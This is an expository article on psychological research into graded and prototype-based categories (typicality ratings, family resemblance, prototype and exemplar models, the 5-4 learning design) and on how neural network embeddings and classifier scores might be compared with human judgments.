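# Graded and Prototype-Based Human Categories as Targets for AI Concept Learning

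## Categories, concepts and learned representations: the background

A category is a set of things that people treat as alike for some purpose, such as birds, furniture or games. Lupyan's *Categorization* (2026) describes categorization as treating different things as the same, which people do whenever they recognise a plant as edible or guess how an unfamiliar dog will behave. People consider some members of a category better examples than others. Nearly everyone agrees that robins and penguins are both birds, but most people find the robin a much better example. Most adults will deny that a bat, which has wings and flies, is a bird, but they will still place it closer to birds than they would a cow.

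In *Hedges* (1973), the linguist George Lakoff reported experiments in which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, then publishing as Eleanor Rosch Heider, had people rank animals by "birdiness", meaning how closely each matched the ideal of a bird. Robins came first, then eagles, then chickens, ducks and geese, then penguins and pelicans, with bats last. Lakoff reasoned that if category membership were a yes-or-no matter, people would have balked at the task or answered at random. He concluded that "A penguin is a bird" is true to a lesser degree than "A robin is a bird".

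That conclusion conflates typicality with graded membership. Typicality is how good an example of a category people judge an item to be. Graded membership is belonging to a category to a degree, and it shows when people disagree, or change their minds, about whether an item belongs at all. Someone can rank penguins well below robins as examples of birds and still think both are fully birds, so such a ranking is good evidence of typicality but, taken alone, rather weak evidence of graded membership.

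An artificial neural network trained on photographs or text can label birds as birds very accurately. If the human category is graded, what should such a network have learned? It could draw the boundary in the right place but contain nothing that corresponds to the difference in typicality between a robin and a penguin. Or it could have its own ordering, in which the penguin ranks high because its black-and-white outline is easy to recognise.

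### Categories in the world, concepts in the head

Psychologists usually use "category" for the things themselves and "concept" for the mental representation of them. In *Categories and Concepts*, a Noba textbook chapter, Gregory Murphy explains that there is a category of trucks in the world and also a concept of trucks in his head, which may or may not be correct. What people know about a category also does not always determine, by itself, which things they put in it. *Categorization and Concepts*, by Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho, cites research in which people credited dolphins and whales with many of the features they associate with fish, such as fins and living in the ocean, but still classified them as mammals.

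Theorists disagree about whether categories or concepts come first. Some hold that the world is already divided into categories, and that learning a concept means building a mental structure that predicts the divisions. Others hold that people produce categories by applying their concepts to the world. Designers of image classifiers put categories first, since people label the images and the network learns to reproduce the labels. The machine counterpart of a concept is a network's learned representation, which in practice means the numbers it computes internally for an input such as a picture of a robin or the word "robin". Researchers can compare these numbers with human judgments without deciding whether the numbers count as concepts.

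### The classical view and the trouble with games

For most of history, philosophers and psychologists assumed that a concept is a kind of definition. Smith and Medin (1981), in *The Classical View*, trace this position to Aristotle and reduce it to a few assumptions. A concept is a single summary description of a whole class. The features in the description are singly necessary, meaning every instance has each of them, and jointly sufficient, meaning anything that has all of them is an instance. For example, a square is a closed figure with four sides of equal length and equal angles. Finally, a narrower concept includes all the defining features of the broader concepts above it, so every square has the defining features of a quadrilateral.

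Here, a feature is necessary only if it is part of what makes something a member of the category. Reliable co-occurrence is not enough. If no bachelor ever wore a wedding ring, all bachelors would be both ringless and unmarried, but only being unmarried would be part of what makes them bachelors. This matters for a learning machine because it has only co-occurrence to learn from unless someone gives it more information.

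The best-known objection comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who asked, in a work published in 1953 after his death, what all games have in common. They don't all involve competition between players, since solitaire is a game, and they don't all have a winner, since ring-around-a-rosy has none. Amusement doesn't define games either, because professional footballers may get little of it from a match, and whistling is an amusement but not a game. Even "bachelor", the stock example of a definable word, is hard to define. "Unmarried male" also covers five-year-old boys and the Pope, and Goldstone and colleagues point out that the definition could be amended indefinitely to exclude such cases. Wittgenstein's alternative was family resemblance, in which members of a category share features with one another, although no feature need be common to all.

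Smith and Medin do not accept this as a disproof. They argue that saying "game" has no defining features amounts to saying that nobody has found them yet, which a good proposal could refute at any time. They add that critics may have been looking at the wrong features. A concept might have a core of abstract or functional features, plus an identification procedure that uses features people can perceive quickly. The defence is logically fair, but the view's supporters still have to find definitions for much of everyday vocabulary. They also have to explain why people waver over borderline cases and rate some clear members above others. One possible explanation is that the gradation belongs only to the identification procedure, while the core is a sharp definition. If that were right, a network with graded scores might resemble how people recognise birds but reveal little about what they take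 a bird to be.

### Typicality, remembered examples and knowledge

Three lines of psychological research replaced the search for definitions. Rosch made typicality central to the first. In 1975, she and Carolyn Mervis described categories as having an internal structure, with a prototype, meaning the clearest cases and best examples, and other members that range from better to poorer examples. They explained how good an example an item is by its family resemblance to the rest of the category. Later writers mostly use "prototype" for a single summary of a category, such as the average or the most common features of its members. That sense is easier to apply to a network, where averaging is a simple operation.

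Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed in 1978 that people remember particular members of a category, called exemplars, and judge a new thing by its similarity to each of them, without needing a summary of the category. In Murphy's example for Noba, an unidentified object on a dinner plate reminds a person of vegetables, meats and fruits they have seen before. The person adds up the object's similarities to the remembered members of each category and chooses the category with the highest total. On both the summary and exemplar accounts, a robin is easy to categorize, because it is similar to any reasonable summary of birds and to many remembered birds. Researchers therefore need experiments with invented categories to tell the two accounts apart.

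Murphy also questioned where the features come from. Birds have eyes and skin as well as wings and feathers, yet only the wings and feathers seem to belong to the idea of a bird. In a 1985 paper, Murphy and Medin argued that people hold their categories together with background knowledge, much of it causal (wings let the animal fly). They argued that neither a weighted list of features nor a store of examples supplies this knowledge. The emphasis on what people know and want has outlasted the original debate. Orenstein (2026), in *Rethinking how our brains use categories to make sense of the world*, reports on a review by the neuroscientist Earl Miller and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who argue that the category "dog" arises from present needs and predictions about what to do (run, or pet it). They reject the view that the brain first takes in neutral sensory data and then compares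 them with a fixed prototype.

### How a network represents a bird

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic on lists of numbers. For an image classifier the first list holds the brightness and colour of every pixel. Each layer of the network takes the list it receives, forms many weighted sums of its entries, applies a simple function to each sum (for instance, replacing negative values with zero) and hands the result to the next layer. In symbols, layer $k$ computes

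$$h_k = f(W_k h_{k-1} + b_k),$$

where $h_{k-1}$ is the incoming list, $W_k$ and $b_k$ are adjustable numbers, and $f$ is the simple function. The adjustable numbers start out more or less random, and training consists of changing them.

There are two common ways to do that. An image classifier trains on photographs that people have labeled with category names. An algorithm measures how far the classifier's scores for a photograph are from the attached name, then changes every adjustable number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A language model trains on text that software has split into words and pieces of words, and it predicts the next piece at each position. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the next piece. The model's numbers are adjusted in the same way, but using far more material.

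An embedding is the list of numbers a network uses to represent a word or an image, treated as a point in a space. A list of 1,000 numbers is a point in 1,000 dimensions. A modern language model starts with a fixed list for each word piece, and later layers mix in information from the surrounding text, so "bird" in a sentence about a garden and "bird" in a recipe end up at different points. Because each layer produces its own embedding, researchers studying how a network represents robins have to choose a layer and, in a language model, a sentence too.

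The last layer of a classifier produces one score per category. These scores are the logits, and they can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The table works this through for an imaginary classifier with only three categories; the logits are invented.

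| Image | Logits: bird, mammal, fish | Probabilities: bird, mammal, fish |
|---|---|---|
| Robin | 4, 0, 0 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 |
| Penguin | 3, 1, 2 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 |
| Bat | 2, 3, 1 | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 |

The first probability in each row is an imperfect measure of typicality. The probabilities must sum to one over the available categories, so each depends on what the other categories are. Removing "fish" from the list raises the penguin's probability of being a bird from 0.67 to 0.88, though nothing about the penguin has changed. Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, so scores of 1, −3 and −3 would give exactly the robin's probabilities.

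Some of the speakers Lakoff consulted accepted "a robin is a bird" and "a penguin is a bird" as simply true, with no difference between them. He guessed that they had graded judgments but converted them into absolute ones by assigning each animal to the category in which its membership was highest. A classifier normally does the same when it reports only the category with the highest score. It labels the robin and the penguin as birds and the bat as a mammal, and the label doesn't show the difference between a score of 0.96 and one of 0.67. Finding out whether a network represents membership as graded therefore requires looking at more than its labels.

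### Measuring closeness and agreement

The usual measure of how close two embeddings are is cosine similarity, which compares the directions in which they point. It multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two lists:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

For $u = (3, 4)$ and $v = (4, 3)$, the products of matching entries are 12 and 12, which sum to 24. Each vector has length $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$, so their cosine similarity is $24/(5 \times 5) = 0.96$. Doubling $v$ to $(8, 6)$ doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the similarity depends only on direction. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle and −1 means opposite directions. Researchers can rank kinds of bird by how similar a network's embedding of each is to its embedding of "bird".

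Comparing that ordering with people's requires human ratings. *Prototypicality norms for 28 semantic categories* (Uyeda and Mandler, 1980) reports ratings from students in San Diego, with 50 students per category, on a scale from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor one). The ratings for five birds appear below beside cosine similarities from an imaginary model.

| Bird | Mean human rating | Human rank | Invented similarity to "bird" | Model rank |
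|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 2.16 | 1 | 0.71 | 2 |
| Eagle | 2.56 | 2 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Owl | 3.40 | 3 | 0.66 | 3 |
| Duck | 3.94 | 4 | 0.58 | 5 |
| Chicken | 4.32 | 5 | 0.61 | 4 |

The Spearman correlation measures agreement between two rank orderings, from −1 for exact reversal to 1 for identity. When there are no ties, one takes the difference $d$ between the two ranks of each item, squares it, and computes

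$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Here the differences are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and their squares sum to 4. With $n = 5$, the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Both columns have to be ranked from best to worst because a low rating on this scale means a good example, so correlating the raw figures would give −0.8.

A correlation of 0.8 across only five birds is weak evidence that a model matches human judgments. Of the 120 possible orderings of five items, eight correlate with the human one at 0.8 or above, so a model that ordered the birds at random would reach 0.8 about one time in fifteen. Uyeda and Mandler had 30 items in each category, which makes a chance correlation that high far less likely. The Spearman correlation also compares only rank order, so it would be the same whether the model rated the robin and the eagle almost equally, as the students did, or far apart.

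### All-or-nothing labels

Ordinary training does not require a network to grade category membership. The label on a photograph is all-or-nothing. In the three-category example, the robin and the penguin both have the target (1, 0, 0), which means certainly a bird. The standard measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labelled category. With the probabilities above, the error is about 0.04 for the robin and 0.41 for the penguin. Training reduces the penguin's error by raising its probability until it, too, is close to 1, so under these labels an intermediate score for penguins is a sign that training is incomplete.

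Typicality gradients can still arise because the network infers labels from pixels, and pictures of robins look more like pictures of other small birds than pictures of penguins do. But these gradients depend on visual similarity and on the number of penguins in the training photographs, so they may or may not match people's.

Text is a less clear-cut case. Each prediction also has a single right answer, the word that came next, but the same opening words continue differently in different places. A model that predicts well therefore has to spread its probability over many continuations, roughly in proportion to how often writers use them. Those writers have human categories, and they sometimes say outright that penguins are odd birds. Text thus gives a language model indirect access to human judgments of typicality, which a photograph labelled "bird" does not contain.

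## Typicality ratings and category norms: what people's judgments show

In 1973 Rosch published ratings for six members of each of eight categories, on a scale from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). *Concepts and Cognitive Science* (Laurence and Margolis, 1999) reproduces her figures for fruit: apple scored 1.3, plum, pineapple and strawberry 2.3 each, fig 4.7 and olive 6.2. Rosch had chosen the six fruits to range from obviously good to obviously poor examples, which made it easy for people to agree. In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, Rosch (1975) set a harder task, in which 209 students rated ten categories of 50 to 60 members each.

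Following the instructions, students first imagined a true red, then an orangish red and a purplish red, to see that some reds are redder than others. They also read that a retriever is a "doggier" dog than a Pekinese, regardless of which one a person would rather own. Then they rated each member from 1 to 7. A 1 meant a very good example of their idea of the category, a 4 meant a moderate fit, and a 7 meant a very poor fit or something that was "not a member at all". An average close to 7 for olives can therefore mean either that people think olives are poor examples of fruit or that they think olives aren't fruit.

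Agreement was very high. When Rosch split the raters at random into two halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.97 or more in every category. Average ratings from students on the west and east coasts of the United States correlated at 0.92 or more. In nine of the ten categories, 95% of students gave the top-rated member a 1. However, these correlations are between averages over many people, and individuals agree much less with one another and with their own earlier ratings. Averages also shift somewhat between studies. Uyeda and Mandler's norms cover the same ten categories, and their average ratings had a mean correlation of 0.89 with Rosch's. The lowest correlation was 0.71, for birds. A network whose scores correlated at 0.7 with one of these sets of bird ratings would therefore match it about as well as the other set does.

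### What typicality does to speed

Typicality also predicts how people perform on tasks that don't ask about it. In a sentence verification task, a person reads a sentence such as "An apple is a fruit" and answers true or false as fast as possible. People answer "true" faster and make fewer mistakes for typical members. In *Principles of Categorization* (1978), Rosch reports that the gap between good and poor members was much larger in ten-year-olds than in adults, and she inferred that children learn the good examples first.

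Laurence and Margolis reject the idea that the delay occurs because atypical members have more features for the mind to check, an explanation that would fit the view that concepts are definitions. They point out that people usually list fewer features for atypical members. Extra checking should also make people slow to judge that a chicken is not a fish, but they aren't slow to judge this.

Rosch also studied what a category's name brings to mind by giving people the name just before a task, a method called priming. The experimenter said a name, such as "furniture", and two seconds later a pair of words or pictures appeared. The participant had to decide quickly whether both belonged to the same category. Some pairs were two copies of one item, which people can match without knowing anything about furniture. Rosch reports that hearing the name still sped up responses to identical pairs of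 good examples and slowed responses to identical pairs of poor ones.

A separate experiment ruled out the possibility that participants didn't count the poor examples as members of the category. To test whether the category name acted only after the pair appeared, by affecting the decision, Rosch ran a version with 20 new students in which the name and the pair appeared together, so that nobody had time to prepare. From the comparison, she concluded that the name had called up something in advance that was more like a good example than a poor one. In later experiments reported in *Priming in semantic categories*, a prime that was similar to the pair produced faster responses than a dissimilar one, even when the experimenters controlled for how well prime and pair matched in typicality. Some of the apparent effect of typicality may therefore be an effect of similarity.

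### Family resemblance

People judge an apple to be a more typical fruit than a coconut. To explain such judgments, Rosch and Mervis (1975) proposed in *Family Resemblances* that typical members share the most attributes with the rest of their category and the fewest with other categories. They tested this in six experiments.

For the first, they took 20 members of each of six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing), spread over the full range of Rosch's ratings. Each of 400 students saw six of the names and had 90 seconds per name to write down attributes, and 20 students saw each name. Two judges then struck out attributes that were plainly false and credited an attribute to any member that plainly had it but whose raters hadn't happened to mention it. Each attribute received a weight equal to the number of members that had it, from 1 to 20, and a member's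 family-resemblance score was the sum of the weights of its attributes:

$$F_i = \sum_{a \in A_i} n_a,$$

where $A_i$ is the set of attributes of member $i$ and $n_a$ is the number of members with attribute $a$. Here is the calculation for a category of just four fruits. The attribute lists are invented, and the ratings are Uyeda and Mandler's.

| Fruit | Attributes, with the number of fruits that have each | Score | Mean rating (1 is best) |
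|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | grows on trees (4), juicy (3), sweet (2), round (2) | 11 | 1.18 |
| Pear | grows on trees (4), juicy (3), sweet (2), narrow at the top (1) | 10 | 1.64 |
| Lemon | grows on trees (4), juicy (3), sour (1), squeezed over fish (1) | 9 | 2.58 |
| Coconut | grows on trees (4), round (2), hard shell (1), contains milk (1) | 8 | 4.78 |

Each fruit has four attributes, so the scores differ only because the apple's attributes are more widely shared than the coconut's. In the real data, students likewise listed about as many attributes for poor examples as for good ones, but fewer other members of the category had the poor examples' attributes.

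The Spearman correlation between these scores and rated typicality ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. Using the logarithm of each weight, which reduces the influence of very common attributes, hardly changed the correlations. Four of the categories had one attribute that belonged to all 20 members, and two had none. The one for fruit was "you eat it", which is also true of other foods. But the five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common and the five least typical had two; for fruit the numbers were 16 and 0. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people feel sure a category must have a definition because they think of its best examples, which do have a lot in common.

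Another group of students rated the similarity of every pair of members in five of the categories, and a scaling program used the ratings to place the members in a space, with similar items close together. Members with higher family-resemblance scores tended to be nearer the centre, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.95. This finding connects most directly with neural networks because an embedding is also a position in a space, so one can test whether typical birds lie near the centre of the bird embeddings.

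The results also supported the second half of the proposal, about other categories. When 400 other students wrote down three categories for each item, the more typical members had fewer strong ties to other categories. With photographs of individual objects, the cars that people rated as better examples had more in common with other cars (a correlation of 0.94) and less with trucks, buses and motorcycles (−0.86).

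Rosch wrote in 1978 that some of the attributes students listed make sense only to a person who already has the category. A chair has a "seat" only to someone who knows what chairs are for, and a piano is "large" for furniture but not for a building. Both the ratings and the attributes come from people who have already learned the category, so a correlation between them can't establish whether the attributes produced the ratings or the reverse.

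To get round this, Rosch and Mervis had students learn categories made of letter strings. One category consisted of JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF and QBLFS, with the letters of each string scrambled. No letter occurs in all six, but the two middle strings have family-resemblance scores of 21 and the two outer ones 15. In categories built this way, students made an average of 2.8 errors on the middle strings while learning and 5.5 on the outer ones. After practice they took 560 milliseconds to classify the middle strings and 692 for the outer ones, and they ranked the middle strings as the best examples. In a comparison category whose strings all had equal scores, there were no significant differences. (The letters of the middle strings were also the ones that students saw most often, so the experiment doesn't separate family resemblance from simple frequency, as Rosch and Mervis acknowledge.)

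In the last experiment, they taught the equal-score category alongside a new rival category that used some of the same letters. A typicality gradient appeared. Strings that shared few letters with the rival were easier to learn, and students judged them better examples. Human typicality thus depends partly on the alternative categories, as a classifier's softmax probabilities do.

### Furniture, chairs and kitchen chairs

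The same object can be called a kitchen chair, a chair or furniture. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, argued that the middle level is special and called it the basic level. They had 200 students list attributes for 90 names at three levels in nine hierarchies, and kept only attributes listed by at least six of the 20 students given each name. After seven judges had corrected the lists, furniture had no attributes left. Chair, table and lamp averaged 7.0, and narrower kinds such as kitchen chair and floor lamp averaged 7.8, so almost all the attributes were added in the step from furniture to the basic level.

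Categories above the basic level, such as furniture, have few common attributes, while categories below it, such as kitchen chair, share most of theirs with their neighbours. Students' descriptions of the movements they make when using objects show the same pattern. They have roughly one movement in common for furniture and about twelve for chairs, tables and lamps, and they sit down on a kitchen chair much as they do on any other.

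The researchers had expected the basic level for living things to be categories like "sparrow" and "eagle", but "bird" already had 14 common attributes and the specific kinds of bird had only 16. For these students, "bird" was a basic-level category, like "chair". The researchers left open whether experts would have a more specific basic level, such as "trout" for someone who studies fish.

This matters for the choice of test cases because the two stock examples of typicality, birds and furniture, are at different levels. Robins and penguins vary around a common body plan, whereas a chair and a radio, both on Rosch's furniture list, have hardly anything in common. A network could reproduce the typicality gradient for birds from appearance alone and still be unable to reproduce the one for furniture.

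### Are bookends furniture?

Typicality ratings do not measure whether people think membership itself comes in degrees, so McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked yes-or-no questions about membership. Thirty Princeton students judged whether each of 540 items belonged to a named category, then repeated the task in a second session. Another 24 students rated the typicality of the same item-category pairs on a scale that went up to 10. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber isn't, and they gave the same answers in both sessions. For items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often reversed their earlier answers. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories have no clear boundaries.

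Typicality and membership can fit together if each person says yes to an item when it is similar enough to the category, and the required similarity varies a little from person to person and from day to day. Everyone will then accept items far above the requirement, however much they differ in typicality. Penguins are probably among these items. Only items close to the requirement will divide people. Hampton, in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed McCloskey and Glucksberg's data and found a strong curve of this sort, in which the probability of a yes rises with typicality.

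Hampton also found systematic departures from the curve. One item in the original data had an average typicality rating of 8.04, although students rejected it as a category member slightly more than half the time. He traced such departures partly to the typicality ratings, which were lower for unfamiliar items and were also influenced by associations unrelated to membership. People may give an unfamiliar fruit a low rating even when they are quite sure it is a fruit.

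### Odd numbers

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, repeated Rosch's 1973 experiments using sports, vehicles, fruits and vegetables, and added four categories that have definitions: odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure. People gave graded ratings to the members of these categories too, and they were quicker to verify the members with better ratings. In a third experiment, new participants first said whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. They judged "odd number" to be well defined, but then still gave its members graded ratings.

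Graded ratings don't show that category membership is graded. People rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, but a whole number is odd if dividing it by two leaves a remainder of one, and 57 meets that condition as fully as 3 does. Rosch's figure of 6.2 for olives therefore can't establish that an olive is only partly a fruit. Verification times don't show graded membership either. The argument doesn't depend on anything peculiar to numbers, so it applies to any category.

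Armstrong and colleagues considered the explanation, which Smith and Medin had also discussed, that gradation belongs to how people identify a concept's members and not to its core. They found that this fit their results fairly well, but then argued that lists of features are too limited to describe concepts at all.

A defender of graded membership can accept the whole argument and point to different evidence. Participants who rate odd numbers unequally still say that the category is well defined, whereas the Princeton students couldn't settle whether bookends are furniture even when asked a yes-or-no question. That is a good reply, but people waver for more than one reason. Someone may waver about a plant because they don't know enough botany, in which case they are missing a fact. For human-made things, Malt attributes the uncertainty to the lack of clear boundaries between categories,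 as when people try to decide whether a television is furniture or an electrical appliance. Learning more about the television would not settle the question. In a paper on vagueness, Hampton relates graded membership to boundaries that people maintain through their use of language.

Even real vagueness doesn't refute the theory that concepts are definitions, because a definition can be just as vague as the word it defines. Laurence and Margolis point out that "black cat" means a cat that is black, although nobody could say whether some cats between grey and black qualify. But the theory still lacks a definition of furniture that is vague about carpets and bookends in the way people's judgments are.

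### Rating a member and thinking of one

Some widely used category norms list how often people name each member of a category and contain no ratings. In 1969 the psychologists William Battig and William Montague published such norms for 56 categories, based on the members college students produced when given each category's name. James Van Overschelde and colleagues updated and expanded these norms in 2004. Such norms need updating because the things people think of change. The furniture items that Uyeda and Mandler took from the 1969 norms include the davenport, the hassock and the hi-fi.

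Rosch also used the 1969 tables to choose what her students would rate, so the two kinds of norms cover much the same items, but they measure different things. To produce "robin", a person has to remember it within the time allowed, which favours words that come easily to mind. A rater is given the word and only has to judge it. Familiarity can still affect that judgment, as Hampton found, but a good example can be rated highly even if nobody recalls it when asked to list members of the category.

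Uyeda and Mandler compared their ratings with Battig and Montague's production frequencies and with how often each word appears in a large sample of written English. These are some of the Spearman correlations, with signs set so that a positive number means better examples are more frequent.

| Category | Ratings and production frequency | Ratings and word frequency | Production frequency and word frequency |
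|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Metal | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Fruit | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Bird | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.11 |
| Toy | 0.06 | −0.25 | 0.42 |
| Mean of all 28 categories | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Typicality ratings clearly correlate with production frequency, but hardly at all for toys. Word frequency predicts typicality poorly on average, although it does quite well for metals. This is partly because word counts ignore meaning. The least typical toy in Uyeda and Mandler's norms is "horse", followed by "gun", and both words are common for reasons that have little to do with toys. Counts of single words also leave out names such as "United States" and "measuring cup". The low correlations therefore don't prove that experience with the things themselves is irrelevant to typicality.

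People tend to name typical members of a category most often, so Uyeda and Mandler advise experimenters to hold either typicality or naming frequency constant while varying the other. The same precaution makes sense for language models, because some birds appear far more often than others in their training text. If a model ranks the robin above the penguin, it may have learned which bird people consider the better example, or only which one they mention more.

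## Category-learning experiments: prototypes against remembered examples

Psychologists use invented categories to test whether people store an average or a collection of remembered examples. This lets them control exactly which members each learner sees, whereas nobody knows which real birds a person has seen.

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, used a procedure typical of the field. Paid volunteers saw cards showing geometric forms, one at a time, and called each card "A" or "B". At first they could only guess, but the experimenter told them after every answer whether it was right. In the best-known of the experiments, training ended when a volunteer classified the whole set without an error or had gone through it 16 times. Volunteers then spent five to ten minutes on an unrelated task before taking a transfer test, which mixed new cards with the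 old ones and gave no feedback. The new cards are especially informative because volunteers can't have memorized the answers.

Michael Posner and Steven Keele published the founding experiment of this kind in 1968. They made each prototype by scattering nine dots over a grid, then distorted it by shifting each dot a little. Learners sorted distortions of several prototypes into categories without seeing the prototypes. On the transfer test, they classified the prototypes about as well as the distortions they had practised on, and better than new distortions. In later experiments with a delay of several days before the test, people forgot the practised patterns faster than the prototypes.

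The obvious explanation is that learners average the patterns as they go and keep the average, along with memories of some particular patterns, which fade sooner. Posner and Keele thought people must keep more than the average. Zubek and Kuncheva (2018) explain in *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* that an average contains no information about how much the members of a category vary. For example, watermelons vary in size more than basketballs do, so a sphere halfway between their typical sizes is more likely to be a watermelon.

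### The two models as formulas

A simple prototype model compares an item with the prototype one feature at a time and adds up the matches. Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, write the probability of a correct answer as

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{G}{2} + (1-G)\sum_k w_k m_k,$$

where $m_k$ is 1 if the item matches its own category's prototype on feature $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, $w_k$ is the attention the learner gives that feature, and the weights sum to 1. $G$ is the share of trials on which the learner simply guesses. With no guessing and equal attention, an item that has three of the prototype's four features gets a probability of 0.75.

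In the context model, Medin and Schaffer's version of the exemplar account, a new item is similar to a stored one to a degree between 0 and 1, which one finds by multiplying together a factor $s_k$ for every feature on which the two differ:

$$S_{ij} = \prod_{k:\,x_{ik} \neq x_{jk}} s_k.$$

Two identical items have a similarity of 1. If every factor is 0.3, one mismatch gives 0.3, two give 0.09 and three give 0.027. The probability of answering "A" is the new item's total similarity to the stored members of A, as a share of its total similarity to everything stored:

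$$P(A \mid i) = \frac{\sum_{j \in A} S_{ij}}{\sum_{j \in A} S_{ij} + \sum_{j \in B} S_{ij}}.$$

A shop mannequin matches a human being on shape, size and clothing, so adding up the matches would make it count as rather human. When the factors are multiplied instead, one small enough factor (for not being alive) can bring the overall similarity close to zero. Multiplication also makes close neighbours count for much more than moderately similar ones. One stored item with one mismatch and another with three together contribute 0.327, whereas two items with two mismatches each together contribute only 0.18, although the total number of mismatches is four in both cases.

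In 1986 Robert Nosofsky generalized the context model to features that vary continuously, such as size or brightness. His generalized context model places items in a space and first computes a distance,

$$d_{ij} = c \sum_k w_k \lvert x_{ik} - x_{jk} \rvert,$$

then turns it into a similarity that falls off exponentially, $S_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}}$, and finally applies the same choice rule. The attention weights $w_k$ again sum to 1, so a learner who attends more to colour becomes less sensitive to differences in shape. The sensitivity $c$ sets how fast similarity drops with distance. Nosofsky points out in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* that this combination reproduces the multiplicative rule, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. For two-valued features, each mismatch multiplies the similarity by $e^{-c w_k}$.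 Four equally weighted features and a sensitivity of about 4.8 give the factor of 0.3 used above.

The choice rule doesn't require people to keep every example and consult all of them each time, which Rosch, among others, found implausible. Medin and Schaffer suggest that an item might call up just one stored pattern, with more similar patterns more likely to come to mind. The probability that this pattern belongs to A is then the ratio in the formula.

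### The 5-4 categories

The two models make the same predictions for most items, so an experiment has to be designed to separate them. Most researchers have used the design from Medin and Schaffer's second experiment, which has five training items in category A and four in category B. According to Goldstone and colleagues, at least 30 studies have used it, with materials that include yearbook photographs and drawings of rocket ships. Each item has four features, and each feature has two possible values, written as 1 and 0. In the original experiment, the features were the colour, shape, size and number of the forms on a card. The code 1010 might mean two small red triangles for one volunteer and something else for another.

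Category A consists of 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111. The more common value of every feature is 1, so the prototype is 1111, which learners don't see in training. Category B consists of 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000, and researchers take 0000 as its prototype, although the second feature is evenly split. A learner could classify all nine items correctly by ignoring the second feature and going by the majority of the other three, so a prototype model with suitable weights can master the task.

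The critical comparison is between 1110 and 1010. Here are their similarities to everything in memory, with a factor of 0.3 per mismatch.

| Stored item | Similarity to 1110 | Similarity to 1010 |
|---|---|---|
| 1110 (A) | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1010 (A) | 0.3 | 1 |
| 1011 (A) | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| 1101 (A) | 0.09 | 0.027 |
| 0111 (A) | 0.09 | 0.027 |
| Total for A | 1.57 | 1.654 |
| 1100 (B) | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 0110 (B) | 0.3 | 0.09 |
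| 0001 (B) | 0.0081 | 0.027 |
| 0000 (B) | 0.027 | 0.09 |
| Total for B | 0.635 | 0.297 |
| Probability of "A" | 0.71 | 0.85 |

The two items have nearly the same total for A, but 1110 has two close neighbours in B and 1010 has none, so the exemplar model predicts that 1010 is easier. The prototype model predicts that 1110 is easier, because it has three of the prototype's four features and 1010 has only two. Changing the attention weights cannot reverse the prototype model's prediction, because the items differ only in the second feature, where 1110 matches the prototype. If a learner ignores that feature entirely, the model predicts that the items are equally easy.

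### What learners did

Thirty-two volunteers learned the categories from cards and made fewer errors on 1010. The table lists their average number of errors alongside the models' probabilities of a correct answer. The prototype probabilities are based on equal attention and no guessing, and the exemplar probabilities use 0.3 throughout.

| Item | Prototype model | Exemplar model | Mean errors |
|---|---|---|---|
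| 0000 (B) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 3.1 |
| 1011 (A) | 0.75 | 0.90 | 3.2 |
| 1010 (A) | 0.50 | 0.85 | 3.3 |
| 0001 (B) | 0.75 | 0.82 | 3.9 |
| 0111 (A) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 4.5 |
| 1101 (A) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 4.8 |
| 1110 (A) | 0.75 | 0.71 | 4.9 |
| 0110 (B) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 5.2 |
| 1100 (B) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 5.5 |

Even when every feature has the same arbitrary value, the exemplar model ranks the nine items by difficulty almost exactly as the learners did, reversing only the two easiest. When Medin and Schaffer fitted a separate value for each feature, the model's ranking of the errors correlated at 0.99 with the learners'. The best additive model, with its weights fitted in the same way, reached 0.81.

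The exemplar model had less of an advantage in the later stages of the experiments. On the transfer test, volunteers called 1010 an A 88% of the time, compared with 78% for 1110, but the difference in their ratings was not reliable, and the two kinds of model predicted the ranking of the transfer results about equally well. In a repetition with schematic faces, only 14 of 32 volunteers mastered the categories. Those 14 made reliably fewer errors on 1010 than on 1110, and all of them responded faster to 1010 in a later speed test. Across all 32 volunteers, the difference in errors was not significant, and accuracy on the transfer test was 97% for both faces.

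The advantage for 1010 is good evidence that people respond to combinations of features, but weaker evidence that they remember the individual cards. Medin and Schaffer aimed their experiments at any model that adds up features independently. One such model stores every item but judges a new one by its average distance from the stored items, and it fails in the same way as a prototype model. A learner who remembered no individual cards, but counted how often pairs and triples of features occurred together in each category, would behave much as the context model predicts.

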